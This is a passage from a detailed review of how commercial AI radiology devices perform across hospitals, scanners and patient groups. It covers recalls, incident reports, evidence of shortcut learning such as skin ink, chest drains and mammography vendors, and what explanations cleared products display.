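Pooled results suggest that commercial systems detect intracranial bleeding at least as well as research algorithms. The meta-analysis *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* reports a sensitivity of 89.9% and a specificity of 95.1% for commercial systems, compared with 89.0% and 92.6% for research algorithms. A newer meta-analysis, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, combines 51 studies of both types and reports a sensitivity of 94.5% and a specificity of 95.3%.

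Good accuracy does not guarantee that the software helps. Researchers at the University of Alabama at Birmingham followed the use of Aidoc's triage product on nearly 10,000 head scans. Radiologists did not become more accurate or finish their reports sooner, according to Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*.

### Several products on the same patients

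When different hospitals test different products, a difference in the results could come from the software or the patients. Testing several products on the same scans removes this ambiguity. Plesner and colleagues did this in 2023 with four commercial chest X-ray tools. Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues used the same design for brain haemorrhage in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (2026), with 4,027 consecutive scans from a large Swedish emergency hospital.

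If one product misses far more disease than another on identical scans, an unusual mix of patients cannot fully explain the gap, because the mix was the same for both. The cause must lie in how the products respond to those patients, which includes their operating points, what they learned in training and any shortcuts. Comparing products this way is less likely to reveal a shortcut they all share, such as relying on chest drains, because they would all miss the same patients.

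The choice of scans can also make certain shortcuts impossible to detect. *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (Antulov, Kusk and colleagues, 2026) tested RapidAI's product in Denmark on consecutive emergency scans, all from one CT scanner. Consecutive scans give a realistic mix of patients, but results from a single scanner cannot show whether the software's accuracy depends on the scanner used.

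### Clots in the lungs

Some of the best results for a cleared product come from detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* covers 3,316 consecutive patients whose doctors suspected an embolism, of whom 717 had one. The software missed 23 of these and the radiologists' original reports missed 60. The software also raised 2 false alarms, compared with 9 in the reports. Readers checked only the scans on which the software and the report disagreed, so clots that both missed weren't counted. This makes both sensitivities look somewhat too high but doesn't remove the software's advantage.

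Performance also held up well in patients with COVID-19, a real distribution shift because the disease changes how the lungs look. *The promise and limitations of artificial intelligence in CTPA-based pulmonary embolism detection* cites two studies of these patients, with more than 2,600 scans in total, that found sensitivities of 91.6% to 93.2% and specificities above 99%.

Finding an embolism is harder on a scan that the doctor ordered for another reason. At least five studies have tested Aidoc's software on this task. Ambrogio, Verdon and colleagues tested it at Guy's and St Thomas', a large public hospital trust in London, in *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings* (2025), and compared their results with those of four other studies, including ones led by Langius-Wiffen, Wiklund and Batra.

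| Test of Aidoc's incidental embolism software | Patients with an embolism | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambrogio and colleagues | 1.6% | 96.4% | 99.8% |
| Langius-Wiffen and colleagues | 2.2% | 95.5% | 99.6% |
| Wiklund and colleagues | 4.0% | 90.7% | 99.8% |
| Batra and colleagues | 1.3% | 82.5% | 99.8% |

Specificity varies little between hospitals, though it differed slightly between two scanner models within the London trust. Ambrogio's team suggests that sensitivity might have been lower in Batra's study because a smaller share of patients had an embolism. This explanation is unconvincing because the share in London was almost as low.

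A more serious problem is that the London team's sensitivity of 96.4% assumes the software missed no embolisms in the scans that radiologists never checked. The software flagged 93 of 5,042 patients, and radiologists confirmed an embolism in 81 of the 93. Because their time was limited, they checked only 106 usable scans from the nearly 4,900 that the software had processed without flagging. Three of the 106 showed an embolism, so the team calculated sensitivity as 81 out of 84.

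The 106 scans were a random sample, so a fairer estimate would scale the result up to all the unflagged scans. If three in every 106 contained an embolism, the software missed about 140, and its sensitivity was about 37%. This estimate rests on only three cases, so the confidence interval is wide, from roughly 17% to 74%. The sample may also have included unusually many embolisms by chance, because 140 missed cases would mean that more than 4% of the patients had one, a higher rate than in any of the tests in the table. Still, the whole interval is far below 96.4%. According to Ambrogio and colleagues, Batra's and Langius-Wiffen's teams checked the negative scans in a similar way, so the other sensitivities in the table may also be too high.

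The finding that matters most to patients does not depend on this calculation. Eleven of the 81 confirmed clots were missing from the original radiology reports, so the software found disease that doctors had overlooked. But a test that checks few of the scans the software did not flag is poorly suited to finding a shortcut, because those scans would include the patients who lack the shortcut feature.

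### The wider figure for AI models

*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 86 deep-learning algorithms in which 81% were less accurate on external data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10 in AUC. The review, by Yu and colleagues (2022), mostly covers research models rather than products that passed an FDA review.

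The 81% is also less alarming than it sounds, because about half of the algorithms would score a little lower on the second test by chance even if changing hospitals made no systematic difference. The share with a large drop is more informative.

In the six newer studies that Suleman and colleagues reviewed themselves, AUC fell by a median of only about 0.03. One of the six tested a CE-marked product for prostate cancer, whose AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.91. Another tested a neck fracture model from a research competition on a group of older trauma patients. The model's sensitivity was 86%, compared with 85% before, but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%, which a hospital that looked only at missed fractures would not have noticed.

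### Recalls

When a manufacturer finds a fault in a device already in use, it may issue a recall, which can mean withdrawing the device or correcting it, for example with a software fix. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database and found 182 recall events involving 60 of the devices. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

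Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the 182 events, but that category is too broad to show how often recalls catch inaccurate AI. Lin and colleagues found recalls for 40 of their 691 devices and give an example of the reason for each. The examples include scans that appeared under the wrong patient's name, flipped images, miscalculated radiation doses and a lubricant that left marks on head scans. Only one describes software whose low sensitivity delayed diagnosis, with no explanation of why its sensitivity was low. None mentions a hospital, scanner or object in the image that misled a model.

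Another analysis, *Regulatory insights from 27 years of artificial intelligence*, attributes half of AI device recalls to device or software design. Software design would arguably include shortcut learning, but it would also include ordinary bugs, such as a crash when a user opens two scans at once, so the figure doesn't show how many recalls involved shortcuts.

In the latest study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined the 903 devices in Windecker's audit. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, after a median of 458 days. They had recalled 7.8% of the devices whose summaries stated that there had been no clinical performance study, 7.2% of those with no information either way, and 2.6% of those with a study.

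Evidence on whether better testing prevents recalls is mixed. In Lee's analysis, devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). When Ren's team accounted for other device characteristics, missing study information was associated with a 39% higher estimated risk of recall at any given time, but the plausible range ran from a 16% reduction to more than a threefold increase.

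In Ren's data, recalls were most strongly linked to hardware. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device and 2.1% of software-only products. Hardware can break in ways that software can't, and some scanners reach the market without a clinical study because bench tests are normal for them. Lee's team did not adjust for whether a product included hardware, so this could account for part of their result.

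### Incident reports

The FDA also collects reports of malfunctions, injuries and deaths in a public database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must file reports, and doctors can do so voluntarily. Lin and colleagues found 489 reports about 36 of the 691 AI devices, of which 458 were for malfunctions, 30 for injuries and one for a death.

Ren's team searched MAUDE and safety notices from regulators in 18 European countries. They found no reports or notices for 826 of the 903 devices. Those 826 included 22 of the 43 recalled devices, so a lack of reports or notices is weak evidence that a device works well.

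A missed finding enters the database only if someone notices it. When a triage product overlooks a collapsed lung, the scan stays in its usual place on the reading list, where it looks like any normal scan. If the radiologist sees the collapse, the patient gets treatment, perhaps later than necessary, and there is no injury to report. If the radiologist misses it too, the error may surface days later or never, and the hospital is likely to treat it as the radiologist's mistake. The American College of Radiology made the related point that radiologists may correct the software in their own report without filing a complaint.

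A single miss also isn't a malfunction, since a product with a stated sensitivity of 90% should miss one case in ten. Suppose a hospital sees 50 pneumothoraces a year, 40 with a drain and 10 without, and its software flags 95% of the first group and 70% of the second. It will miss two patients with drains and three without. The total of five misses matches the stated sensitivity, and even someone who reviewed all five would see nothing odd about three of them having no drain. To notice that the software does worse on patients without drains, someone would have to compare the misses with all 50 cases, and convincing evidence would take data from several years or several hospitals.

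Incident reports are a poor source for that comparison because they describe individual failures and rarely include how many similar patients the software handled correctly. Someone reporting a missed pneumothorax also has no reason to mention that the patient had no drain unless they already suspect that drains matter.

A manufacturer that discovers a shortcut may fix it without leaving a record that identifies the problem as a shortcut. It can retrain the model on better-balanced images and release the result as a routine new version. Lee and colleagues note that their count excludes software updates not labelled as recalls. If there is a recall, the notice may give the reason only as low sensitivity or a software error.

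## How often was a confounder or site effect found in a marketed device?

Nobody appears to have counted how many marketed imaging devices depend on a confounder or perform differently between hospitals. Recalls and incident reports almost never mention shortcuts, so the evidence comes from scattered published tests of individual marketed products, mostly for skin cancer, pneumothorax and breast cancer.

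The closest to a systematic count is a review of 545 validation studies by Walston and colleagues. Seventy-seven of the studies gave both the size of each subgroup and the product's results in it, and these covered 52 of the review's 252 products, about one in five. But Walston and colleagues recorded whether a study reported subgroup results, not whether the results differed between subgroups, so these figures don't give a rate of problems.

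Of all 545 studies, 67 gave results by age group, 62 by sex and 9 by race or ethnicity. The review did not cover results for patients with and without a chest drain. Subgroup results were most common in chest X-ray studies (24 of 79) and much less common in CT studies (21 of 215). They have not become clearly more common over time.

Many of the studies are too small to find a moderate difference. Walston and colleagues calculated that a test of tuberculosis detection software would need 139 male and 139 female patients with tuberculosis to measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points for each sex. They judged that 14 of 21 published datasets probably fell short. A test of pneumothorax detection software would need a similar number of patients with an undrained pneumothorax to measure sensitivity that precisely in this group. A smaller test could easily miss a model's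 slight reliance on drains.

Without a count of affected products, the next best evidence comes from tests in which researchers named a suspected feature in advance and checked whether it mattered.

### Ink, scale bars and dark corners

The clearest evidence concerns software that looks for melanoma in dermoscopic images, which are magnified photographs of the skin. Doctors often mark suspicious moles with a violet surgical pen, so ink may be more common in pictures of melanomas than of harmless moles. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) describes a test of whether the ink affected a classifier approved for sale in Europe. The researchers photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, first without ink and then with it. They also cropped the marked pictures to remove the ink.

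| Images | Harmless moles flagged (of 107) | Melanomas flagged (of 23) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 17 | 22 | 0.969 |
| Ink | 58 | 23 | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 3 | 23 | 0.993 |

Ink more than tripled the false alarms, cutting specificity from 84.1% to 45.8%. Each mole served as its own control, so differences between patients cannot explain the change. This is the strongest kind of evidence described earlier, in which the output changes when only the suspected feature does.

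The AUC fell far less than the specificity. Every lesion in the second set of pictures had ink, which raised the scores of moles and melanomas alike and left their ranking mostly unchanged. A manufacturer that reported only the AUC would have seen a small drop, while a clinic would have had 41 extra false alarms.

The ink could even make the software look better in an ordinary validation. If a clinic had marked all the melanomas and none of the moles, sensitivity would have been 100% and specificity 84.1%, slightly better than the results with no ink.

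The cropped pictures are harder to interpret. If ink were the only problem, cropping it out should have brought the false alarms back to about 17, but they fell to 3. Cropping also removes the surrounding skin and makes the lesion fill more of the picture, so something besides ink must have affected the scores.

In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) studied scale bars, the small rulers that some cameras print on the image. They tested Moleanalyzer-pro, made by the German company FotoFinder, by digitally adding six manufacturers' scale bars to pictures of the 130 lesions. The two studies share a trial registration and the same mix of lesions, which suggests they tested the same product, though the 2021 version was trained on more images.

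Without a bar, specificity was 87.9%. Two of the six bars made no significant difference, but the other four cut it to between 0% and 43.9%. With the worst one, the software flagged every harmless mole and still missed at least one melanoma. No bar changed sensitivity significantly, although 23 melanomas are too few to rule out a modest effect.

The scale bar depends on the make of camera, so a test at several clinics would miss this fault if none of them used an affected make.

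The same group tested dark corners, which appear when the round edge of the lens shows in a rectangular picture. In *Dark corner artefact and diagnostic performance of a market-approved neural network*, Sies, Winkler and colleagues (2021) added small, medium and large dark corners to pictures of 233 lesions. Small and medium ones had little effect. Large ones cut specificity from 96.5% to 87.9%, raising the number of false alarms from 6 to 21 among the 173 benign lesions. The AUC was 0.961 without dark corners and 0.962 with large ones, so the network still separated benign from malignant lesions about as well, but its threshold no longer suited the images.

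These experiments show that the model's output depends on ink, certain scale bars and large dark corners. Each is a shortcut in the strict sense only if it accompanied melanoma in the training data. The 2019 paper suggests that ink did, since many of the melanoma pictures may have contained markings. A scale bar could instead disrupt the model because similar bars were rare in training. A patient with a harmless mole gets the same false alarm either way, but the remedy differs. For ink, the developer would need to break the link between markings and melanoma, while for an unfamiliar scale bar, adding training pictures that contain one might be enough.

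### Drains and pneumothorax

The best-known evidence on chest drains comes from research models, which don't count as marketed devices. In *Impact of Confounding Thoracic Tubes and Pleural Dehiscence Extent*, Rueckel, Trappmann and colleagues tested two algorithms already trained on public data, including CheXNet, a well-known model for chest X-rays. The team assembled 6,434 X-rays of patients lying on their backs, of which 1,652 showed a pneumothorax. Radiologists recorded any drains and the size of each pneumothorax.

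CheXNet's AUC rose as high as 0.875 when it had to distinguish patients with large, drained pneumothoraces from patients with healthy lungs and no drain. The algorithms could not distinguish patients with undrained pneumothoraces from patients who had a drain but no pneumothorax. Size also mattered, since CheXNet's AUC was 0.722 for pneumothoraces under 1 cm and 0.818 for those over 2 cm, but the drain had the larger effect.

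A follow-up, *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, suggests that developers can reduce this dependence. It compares CheXNet with three newer algorithms on 3,062 X-rays. One of the newer algorithms was trained on images marked to show where the lung had come away from the chest wall. It reached an AUC of 0.877, compared with at most 0.778 for established algorithms trained only on public data without such markings, and drains affected it significantly less. The newer algorithms also differed in design and in the source of their images, so the markings may not explain all of the improvement.

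*Evaluation of an artificial intelligence model for detection of pneumothorax* (Hillis, Bizzo, Mercaldo and colleagues, 2022) is the most relevant test of an FDA-cleared product, Annalise Enterprise CXR Triage Pneumothorax. The product's maker paid for the study, and Harrison.ai, which later petitioned the FDA for exemptions, lists the study on its website as evidence.

The test covered 985 X-rays from four hospitals in one US network, 435 of them with a pneumothorax. For each X-ray whose report described a pneumothorax, the team also took the same machine's next X-ray without one, which kept differences between machines from inflating the result. The device had an AUC of 0.979, a sensitivity of 94.3% and a specificity of 92.0%. It also did well for men and women, in every age group, and for all but two very small groups of X-ray equipment.

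The radiologists who set the reference standard also noted ten other findings, including drains. The device flagged more than half of the patients who had a visible drain but no pneumothorax (specificity below 50%). The same happened with air under the skin and air in the centre of the chest, which also often accompany a pneumothorax. Hillis and colleagues suggest that the model may be using all three findings to identify the condition.

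Even among patients with drains, the AUC stayed above 0.90. The device could still tell which of them had a pneumothorax, but its threshold was too low for patients with drains, much as the melanoma software's was for inked moles. This is consistent with a model that recognises a collapsed lung and also raises the score when it detects a drain. Sensitivity stayed above 80% with or without a drain, so the model was not simply detecting drains.

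A patient with a drain but no visible pneumothorax has probably had one recently, so the device may be reacting to what remains of it rather than to the drain. The radiologists had only the X-rays, so they may also have missed small pockets of air that a CT scan would have shown. The finding therefore belongs on the middle rung, though it is still the strongest published sign of a drain shortcut in a cleared product. It appeared only because someone had recorded the drains.

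A more recent test of another product used CT and found no effect of chest drains on detection. Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, studied Fujifilm's CXR-AID at the University of Tokyo Hospital, which already used it in routine care. They counted each side of the chest separately, which gave 114 sides with a pneumothorax and 340 without. The software found 34 of the 50 pneumothoraces with a drain (68%) and 42 of the 64 without one (66%).

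With so few patients, the true difference in detection rates could be as large as 15 to 20 percentage points in either direction. Pneumothorax size may also have hidden an effect of the drain. A drain removes air, so the pneumothoraces that remained in treated patients may have been small, and the software found only 45% of small ones compared with 97% of large ones. If drained pneumothoraces were harder to detect on average, equal detection rates could mean that the drain was helping the software find them.

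The two results are compatible because Hillis and colleagues found the problem in patients who had a drain but no pneumothorax, whereas the Tokyo comparison covered only patients who had a pneumothorax. The Tokyo team also listed the causes of the software's 19 false alarms. Ten were skin folds and only two were medical devices outside the body, which suggests that drains were not a major source.

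Nakamura and colleagues also report that the software was more likely to detect a pneumothorax in patients with chronic lung disease, which could point to a different confounder. But their table lists nine missed cases with emphysema and only seven with chronic lung disease, even though emphysema is one of the chronic lung diseases they looked for. The association is too doubtful to count until someone explains this discrepancy.

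### Mammography machines

The largest effects are in mammography, and they involve several products at once. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) ran three commercial systems (Lunit INSIGHT MMG, Vara and MammoScreen) on screening images from three Swedish regions. The main dataset had 7,790 examinations of women with breast cancer and 38,509 of women without. The team set each system's threshold so that the system would find as many cancers as two radiologists, then tested what would happen if a hospital set the threshold using images from machines unlike its own.

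The changes below are relative to a threshold set on the right make of machine. The published results identify the systems only by number.

| System | Threshold from Philips images, used on GE images | Threshold from GE images, used on Philips images |
|---|---|---|
| AI-1 | 30% fewer cancers found, 78% lower false-positive rate | 33% more cancers found, 442% higher false-positive rate |
| AI-2 | 13% fewer cancers, 39% lower | 11% more cancers, 63% higher |
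| AI-3 | 33% fewer cancers, 70% lower | 33% more cancers, 436% higher |

Suppose that with the right threshold, AI-1 would find 6 cancers and raise 30 false alarms for every 1,000 women screened on Philips machines. With the GE threshold, it would find 8 cancers but raise about 163 false alarms. If a hospital with GE machines and the same starting figures used the Philips threshold, AI-1 would find about 4 cancers and raise 7 false alarms. Staff there might well be pleased with the low false-alarm rate, because they would not learn of the missed cancers until later.

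The team also mixed images from different makes of machine, as a careless test might. When the women with cancer came from Philips sites and the healthy women from GE sites, the AUC of all three systems rose significantly. The reverse mixture lowered it. The software was the same each time, so a test in which the make of machine is correlated with the diagnosis can make a product look better or worse than it is. Zech and colleagues found the same distortion when they pooled pneumonia images from two hospitals.

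Something other than the make of machine may also have caused these differences. One of the three regions used Philips and the other two used GE, so differences between makes may partly reflect differences between regions. Women's ages and breast density were similar across the sites, which rules out the most obvious alternatives. But the systems' performance also differed between the two GE regions, probably because of different machine models and software versions.

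The recall rate of Mia, a CE-marked product from Kheiron Medical Technologies, depended heavily on the software version of the imaging machine. Mia had an AUC of 0.95 on 55,916 screening examinations from north-east Scotland, but with its preset threshold it would have recalled 47.7% of the women for further tests, compared with the 5.0% the screening service actually recalled. Kheiron then calculated a new threshold from local images, which lowered the recall rate for only part of the period. On each of four machines, the rate jumped on the date the machine's own software was upgraded. Monthly recall rates were between 8% and 13% before the upgrade and between 24% and 39% after it.

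Nobody had changed the AI, and the first human reader's recall rate stayed in roughly the same range, so the women were probably not very different. The four machines received the upgrade at different times and the jump followed each time, so the upgrade is almost certainly the cause. With one threshold for each software version, Mia would have recalled 13.0% of the women in the test set and found 277 of the 303 cancers detected at screening. The first human reader recalled 5.4% and found 261.

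By contrast, *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (2023), a larger study from Mia's manufacturer, reports that performance carried over between makes of equipment. It covers 275,900 mammograms. Both results can be correct, because a product may work on several makes when the threshold suits each of them and still go wrong when one machine's software changes.

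### When a wrong threshold is a shortcut

Mia's jump in recalls and the differences between the Swedish regions are site effects, but neither necessarily involves a shortcut. A mammography machine adjusts contrast and sharpens edges before anyone sees the image, and a change in that processing can raise every woman's score even if the model bases its scores on breast tissue, as it should.

A shortcut could produce the same pattern. If most of the cancers in a training set came from Philips machines, a model might learn to raise the score of every image that looks like it came from one. At a new hospital with Philips machines, the scores would again be too high for everyone, while the ranking of women would be largely unchanged. Resetting the threshold would fix much of the problem in both cases, so a successful fix doesn't reveal the cause. Rescaling also recovered much of the lost accuracy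 in Kina and Petersen's drain experiment, where the cause was a shortcut.

The training data could settle the question. If a developer's records show that women with and without cancer were spread evenly across machine makes and software versions, the model is unlikely to have learned to treat the machine as a sign of cancer. A reviewer may be able to check this if the manufacturer has followed the FDA's draft guidance. The Swedish and Scottish researchers couldn't, because they had only the finished products.

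All three Swedish systems had a higher AUC on Philips images than on GE images, meaning that they ranked women more accurately on Philips images. Changing the threshold would not remove this gap, which could come from clearer images, more Philips examples in training, or the other differences between the regions.

Differences in image dates can cause similar problems. When Schurz and colleagues set thresholds using healthy women from 2008–2012 and women with cancer from 2015–2019, false-positive rates rose by 87% to 130%. They attributed this mainly to changes in machines and software over those years. A manufacturer that combines recent cancer cases with an older archive of normal mammograms could make the same mistake without noticing.

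### Age, race and breast density

Tomosynthesis is a form of mammography that builds a layered picture from X-rays taken at several angles. In 2024, Derek Nguyen of Duke University and colleagues examined how often a cleared AI product raised false alarms on these scans in different groups of women. According to Health Imaging's *Age, race and density status influence AI performance on mammogram reads*, age, race and breast density all affected the results.

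Density is the easiest of the three to explain without a shortcut. Dense tissue appears white on a mammogram, as tumours do, and can hide a tumour or resemble one. Schurz and colleagues found that their three systems did worst in the densest breasts, and they note that radiologists do too, so these images are probably just harder to read.

Age is less clear. Breast cancer becomes more common as women get older, so a model that can recognise an older breast could use age as a shortcut, raising the score on that basis alone. Some developers might defend this because doctors also consider age, but it would lead to the double counting that Badgeley and colleagues simulated for hip fractures.

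A difference by race is the hardest to interpret. The training set may have contained few women from some groups, those women may have attended hospitals with different machines, or the groups may have differed in age and breast density. The model could also have learned to associate some feature of the image with both race and cancer. Comparing false-alarm rates cannot separate these possibilities, and it leaves out missed cancers. A group may have few false alarms because its scores are lower, in which case the product could also be missing more cancers in that group.

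Researchers could check whether a performance gap between groups of women comes from a shortcut or a harder subgroup by matching the women on age, breast density and machine and seeing whether the gap remains. They could also compare the software with radiologists on the same scans. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) takes the second approach, comparing 11 AI models with radiologists across seven characteristics of the examination, including machine version, compression force and breast thickness. If a setting affected only the AI, a generally poorer image would be an unlikely explanation.

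Nguyen blamed the data used for training and testing. Healthcare in Europe quotes him as saying that "the FDA does not require diverse datasets for validation". That oversimplifies the special controls, which do have requirements on subgroups. But without a minimum result for each group, a product could be cleared despite far more false alarms in one group than another.

### The tally

The table below sorts the published comparisons by what they can prove. It includes the tests of software for neck fractures, brain haemorrhage and pulmonary embolism described earlier, and leaves out tests that did not compare features, groups or sites.

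| Rung | Product and status | Comparison | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Melanoma classifier (Europe) | Same lesions with and without ink | Specificity fell from 84.1% to 45.8% | *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* |
| Top | Moleanalyzer-pro (Europe) | Same lesions with six scale bars | Specificity fell with four of them | Winkler and colleagues |
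| Top | Moleanalyzer-pro (Europe) | Same lesions with dark corners | Specificity fell only with large ones | Sies and colleagues |
| Middle | Annalise pneumothorax triage (FDA-cleared) | Drain visible or not | Specificity below 50% with a drain | Hillis and colleagues |
| Middle | CXR-AID (sold in Japan) | Drained and undrained pneumothoraces | No significant difference | Nakamura and colleagues |
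| Middle | CheXNet and another research algorithm | Drained and undrained patients | No ability to tell some groups apart | Rueckel and colleagues |
| Middle | Lunit, Vara and MammoScreen (commercial) | GE and Philips machines | Large changes at a fixed threshold | Schurz and colleagues |
| Middle | Mia (CE-marked) | Before and after a machine's software upgrade | Recall rate roughly tripled | Scottish screening data |
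| Middle | Tomosynthesis product (FDA-cleared) | Age, race and density | False alarms differed | Health Imaging |
| Middle | Aidoc, neck fractures (FDA-cleared) | Scanner model and imaging location | No link with errors | Voter and colleagues |
| Middle | Aidoc, haemorrhage (FDA-cleared) | Image quality and texture | Did not explain the errors | Voter's group |
| Middle | Aidoc, haemorrhage (FDA-cleared) | Inpatients and outpatients | Sensitivity 90% and 54%, with 13 outpatient bleeds | Trauma centre test |
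| Middle | Aidoc, incidental embolism (FDA-cleared) | Two scanner models | Small difference in specificity | Ambrogio and colleagues |
| Bottom | Aidoc, neck fractures (FDA-cleared) | Original validation and three hospital tests | Sensitivity 95.8%, then 54.9% to 83.3% | Small, Voter and an ARRS abstract |
| Bottom | RapidAI, haemorrhage (commercial) | Three tests | Specificity 84.4% to 99.5% | Earlier reviews |
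| Bottom | Aidoc, incidental embolism (FDA-cleared) | Four tests | Sensitivity 82.5% to 96.4% | Ambrogio and colleagues |

Researchers have checked ten of these marketed products (counting the skin classifier once) for an effect of equipment, treatment, place of care or marks on the image. Six showed a clear effect: the skin classifier, the Annalise device and the four mammography systems. The evidence of an effect is weak or mixed for Aidoc's haemorrhage and embolism products, and researchers found no effect in CXR-AID or Aidoc's neck fracture software.

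Six out of ten is not an estimate of how common the problem is. In the four mammography systems, the effect may only reflect a threshold that didn't suit the machine. Only the skin classifier has the strongest level of evidence that it depends on something other than the lesion. The Annalise device is the next most likely case of a shortcut, but another explanation hasn't been ruled out.

The proportion is probably too high, partly because researchers tend to test features they already suspect, such as ink on moles. A test that finds a dramatic failure is also easier to publish than one that finds nothing. Walston and colleagues point out that leading journals may not consider a check on an existing product new enough, which would most affect tests that find no problem.

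Other factors lower the apparent number of affected products. Many products have had only one published test, and a hospital that never recorded which patients had drains cannot use its archive to check whether a device relies on them. A small study may find no significant difference when a real one exists, as could have happened in Tokyo. Manufacturers may also withhold unfavourable results, although the company-funded Annalise study did report one. Walston and colleagues found no link between manufacturer funding and subgroup reporting, but their data are compatible with the odds of reporting subgroups in manufacturer-funded studies being anywhere from half to nearly double those in other studies.

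The second group of influences is probably stronger for shortcuts in the strict sense, because so few products have been tested in a way that could prove a shortcut. None of the table's comparisons for FDA-cleared devices changed a suspected feature while keeping the patient the same. Three tests of the skin classifier did, and in each, at least one version of the feature sharply increased false alarms.

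## Do cleared devices explain their outputs?

Someone has to suspect a particular feature before they can test a product for a shortcut, and an explanation of the model's output could prompt that suspicion. If a heat map over a chest X-ray highlighted a chest drain and not the edge of the lung, a radiologist or developer would know what to test next. But most cleared products give the clinician no explanation, and public FDA records contain no clear case of anyone using an explanation to look for a shortcut.

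### What the products show

McNamara and colleagues recorded what each of the 104 products in their database shows the clinician, relying mainly on the public summaries. They counted an output as an explanation only if it supported the product's core prediction. If software flags a head scan for bleeding, the flag is the core prediction, while the position of the bleed or a set of similar scans from the training data would be an explanation.

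| Type of explanation | What the clinician might see | Products (of 104) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only a flag or score for the whole scan | At least 61 |
| Localization | A box or heat map | 20 to 43 |
| Semantic | A descriptive word, such as "round" | 5 |
| Quantitative | A measurement, such as 2 cm | 5 |
| Exemplar | Similar images from the training data | 1 |
| Counterfactual | A copy of the image, changed just enough to reverse the prediction | 0 |

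The first two rows give ranges because 23 of the products could fall in either row, and a product that draws a box may also give a measurement. Of the rest, the 61 triage products offer no explanation, and the 20 detection products all mark suspected lesions.

The two rarest types of explanation, similar training images and counterfactuals, could help reveal a shortcut. If a product flagged a pneumothorax and displayed five similar training images, all with chest drains, the radiologist would have reason to wonder about the drains. A counterfactual that removed the drain and left the collapsed lung unchanged would be a stronger hint. Only one of the 104 products offered either type.

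Most core predictions were also a plain yes or no. Among the rest, numerical scores were three times as common as categories such as "low" and "high". A score gives the user slightly more information. A radiologist might notice if a patient's score rose from 0.6 to 0.9 after a doctor inserted a drain, even though the lung looked no worse. A yes-or-no product with a threshold of 0.5 would flag both X-rays, so the radiologist wouldn't see the change.

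### Why triage software shows so little

"None" is the most common category because triage is the most common use, and the FDA's definition of triage software rules out an explanation. The definition dates from ContaCT, stroke software that Viz.ai submitted in September 2017 and the agency authorised in February 2018. FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) added it to the regulations. Triage software must not mark a scan or direct clinicians to any part of it. For one of the triage product codes, the FDA adds that the device provides no information from its image analysis other than triage and notification, which would exclude a written description of the finding as well as a box.

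A manufacturer can still sell software that marks the image, but it belongs to another device type, for which the company would usually need a reader study. Adding a heat map to a triage product could therefore make clearance much more expensive.

In the same order, the FDA lists the risk that clinicians will use a triage result to interpret a scan or support a diagnosis. Marks on the image would encourage this, which is probably why the definition excludes them. McNamara and colleagues also cite an FDA letter reminding clinicians that triage software for blocked arteries in the brain is not diagnostic and cannot rule out a blockage.

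The effect varies by disease. All 14 products for brain haemorrhage in the database were triage devices, so none marked the suspected bleed. The 14 breast cancer products included triage, detection, diagnosis and combined devices.

The Annalise pneumothorax device, which raised many false alarms in patients with drains, is also a triage product. The FDA (2025) has since cleared another version of the Annalise software, which checks chest X-rays for pneumothorax and four other findings. According to its public summary, the software is "not intended to direct attention to specific portions of an image". If a radiologist opened a flagged X-ray and saw a drain but no collapsed lung, the software would not show what had triggered the alert.

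### Boxes, maps and explanations

Boxes and heat maps are in the same row of the table because both show the clinician where to look. But they can be produced in very different ways, which matters for finding shortcuts.

The box that a detection product draws is part of its output. The FDA's definition of combined detection and diagnosis software, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces, includes information about the presence, location and characteristics of findings. DeepHealth's Saige-Dx is software of this type for finding breast cancer on tomosynthesis scans. According to a summary of its latest version on the FDA website, dated June 2026, it draws a box around each suspected lesion, gives the lesion a suspicion level, and uses these results to calculate a level for the whole examination. For the validation tests, radiologists marked the position of every cancer, so the manufacturer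 could check whether the boxes were in the right place.

A saliency map is a heat map, produced by a separate calculation, that estimates how much each part of an image affected a model's score. Unlike a box, which is correct if it contains a lesion, a saliency map is correct if the highlighted area influenced the model, even if there is no disease there. A map that highlights a chest drain may correctly show that the model relied on the drain instead of signs of disease.

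A correct box shows much less about how the model reached its answer. Suppose a detection model was trained on radiologists' boxes, most of which surround air at the top of the lung. If the model also uses drains as evidence of pneumothorax, a drain in the image may raise its confidence, but the model may still draw its box at the top of the lung. The box would look right, and nothing would mark the drain. Similarly, if a mammography model raises every score on images from one make of machine, no one spot in the image accounts for the increase.

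Some products display prediction maps that look like saliency maps. For example, according to FDA text about the device, Avenda's prostate cancer software combines MRI scans with biopsy results and clinical data, then displays a map with a cancer probability for each small volume of the prostate. The map shows where the software predicts cancer, but not whether that prediction came from the scan or the biopsy.

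Words and measurements have the same limitation. A product may describe a lesion as round and 2 cm wide without using either property in its cancer score, so the clinician learns more about the lesion but not necessarily how the model scored it.

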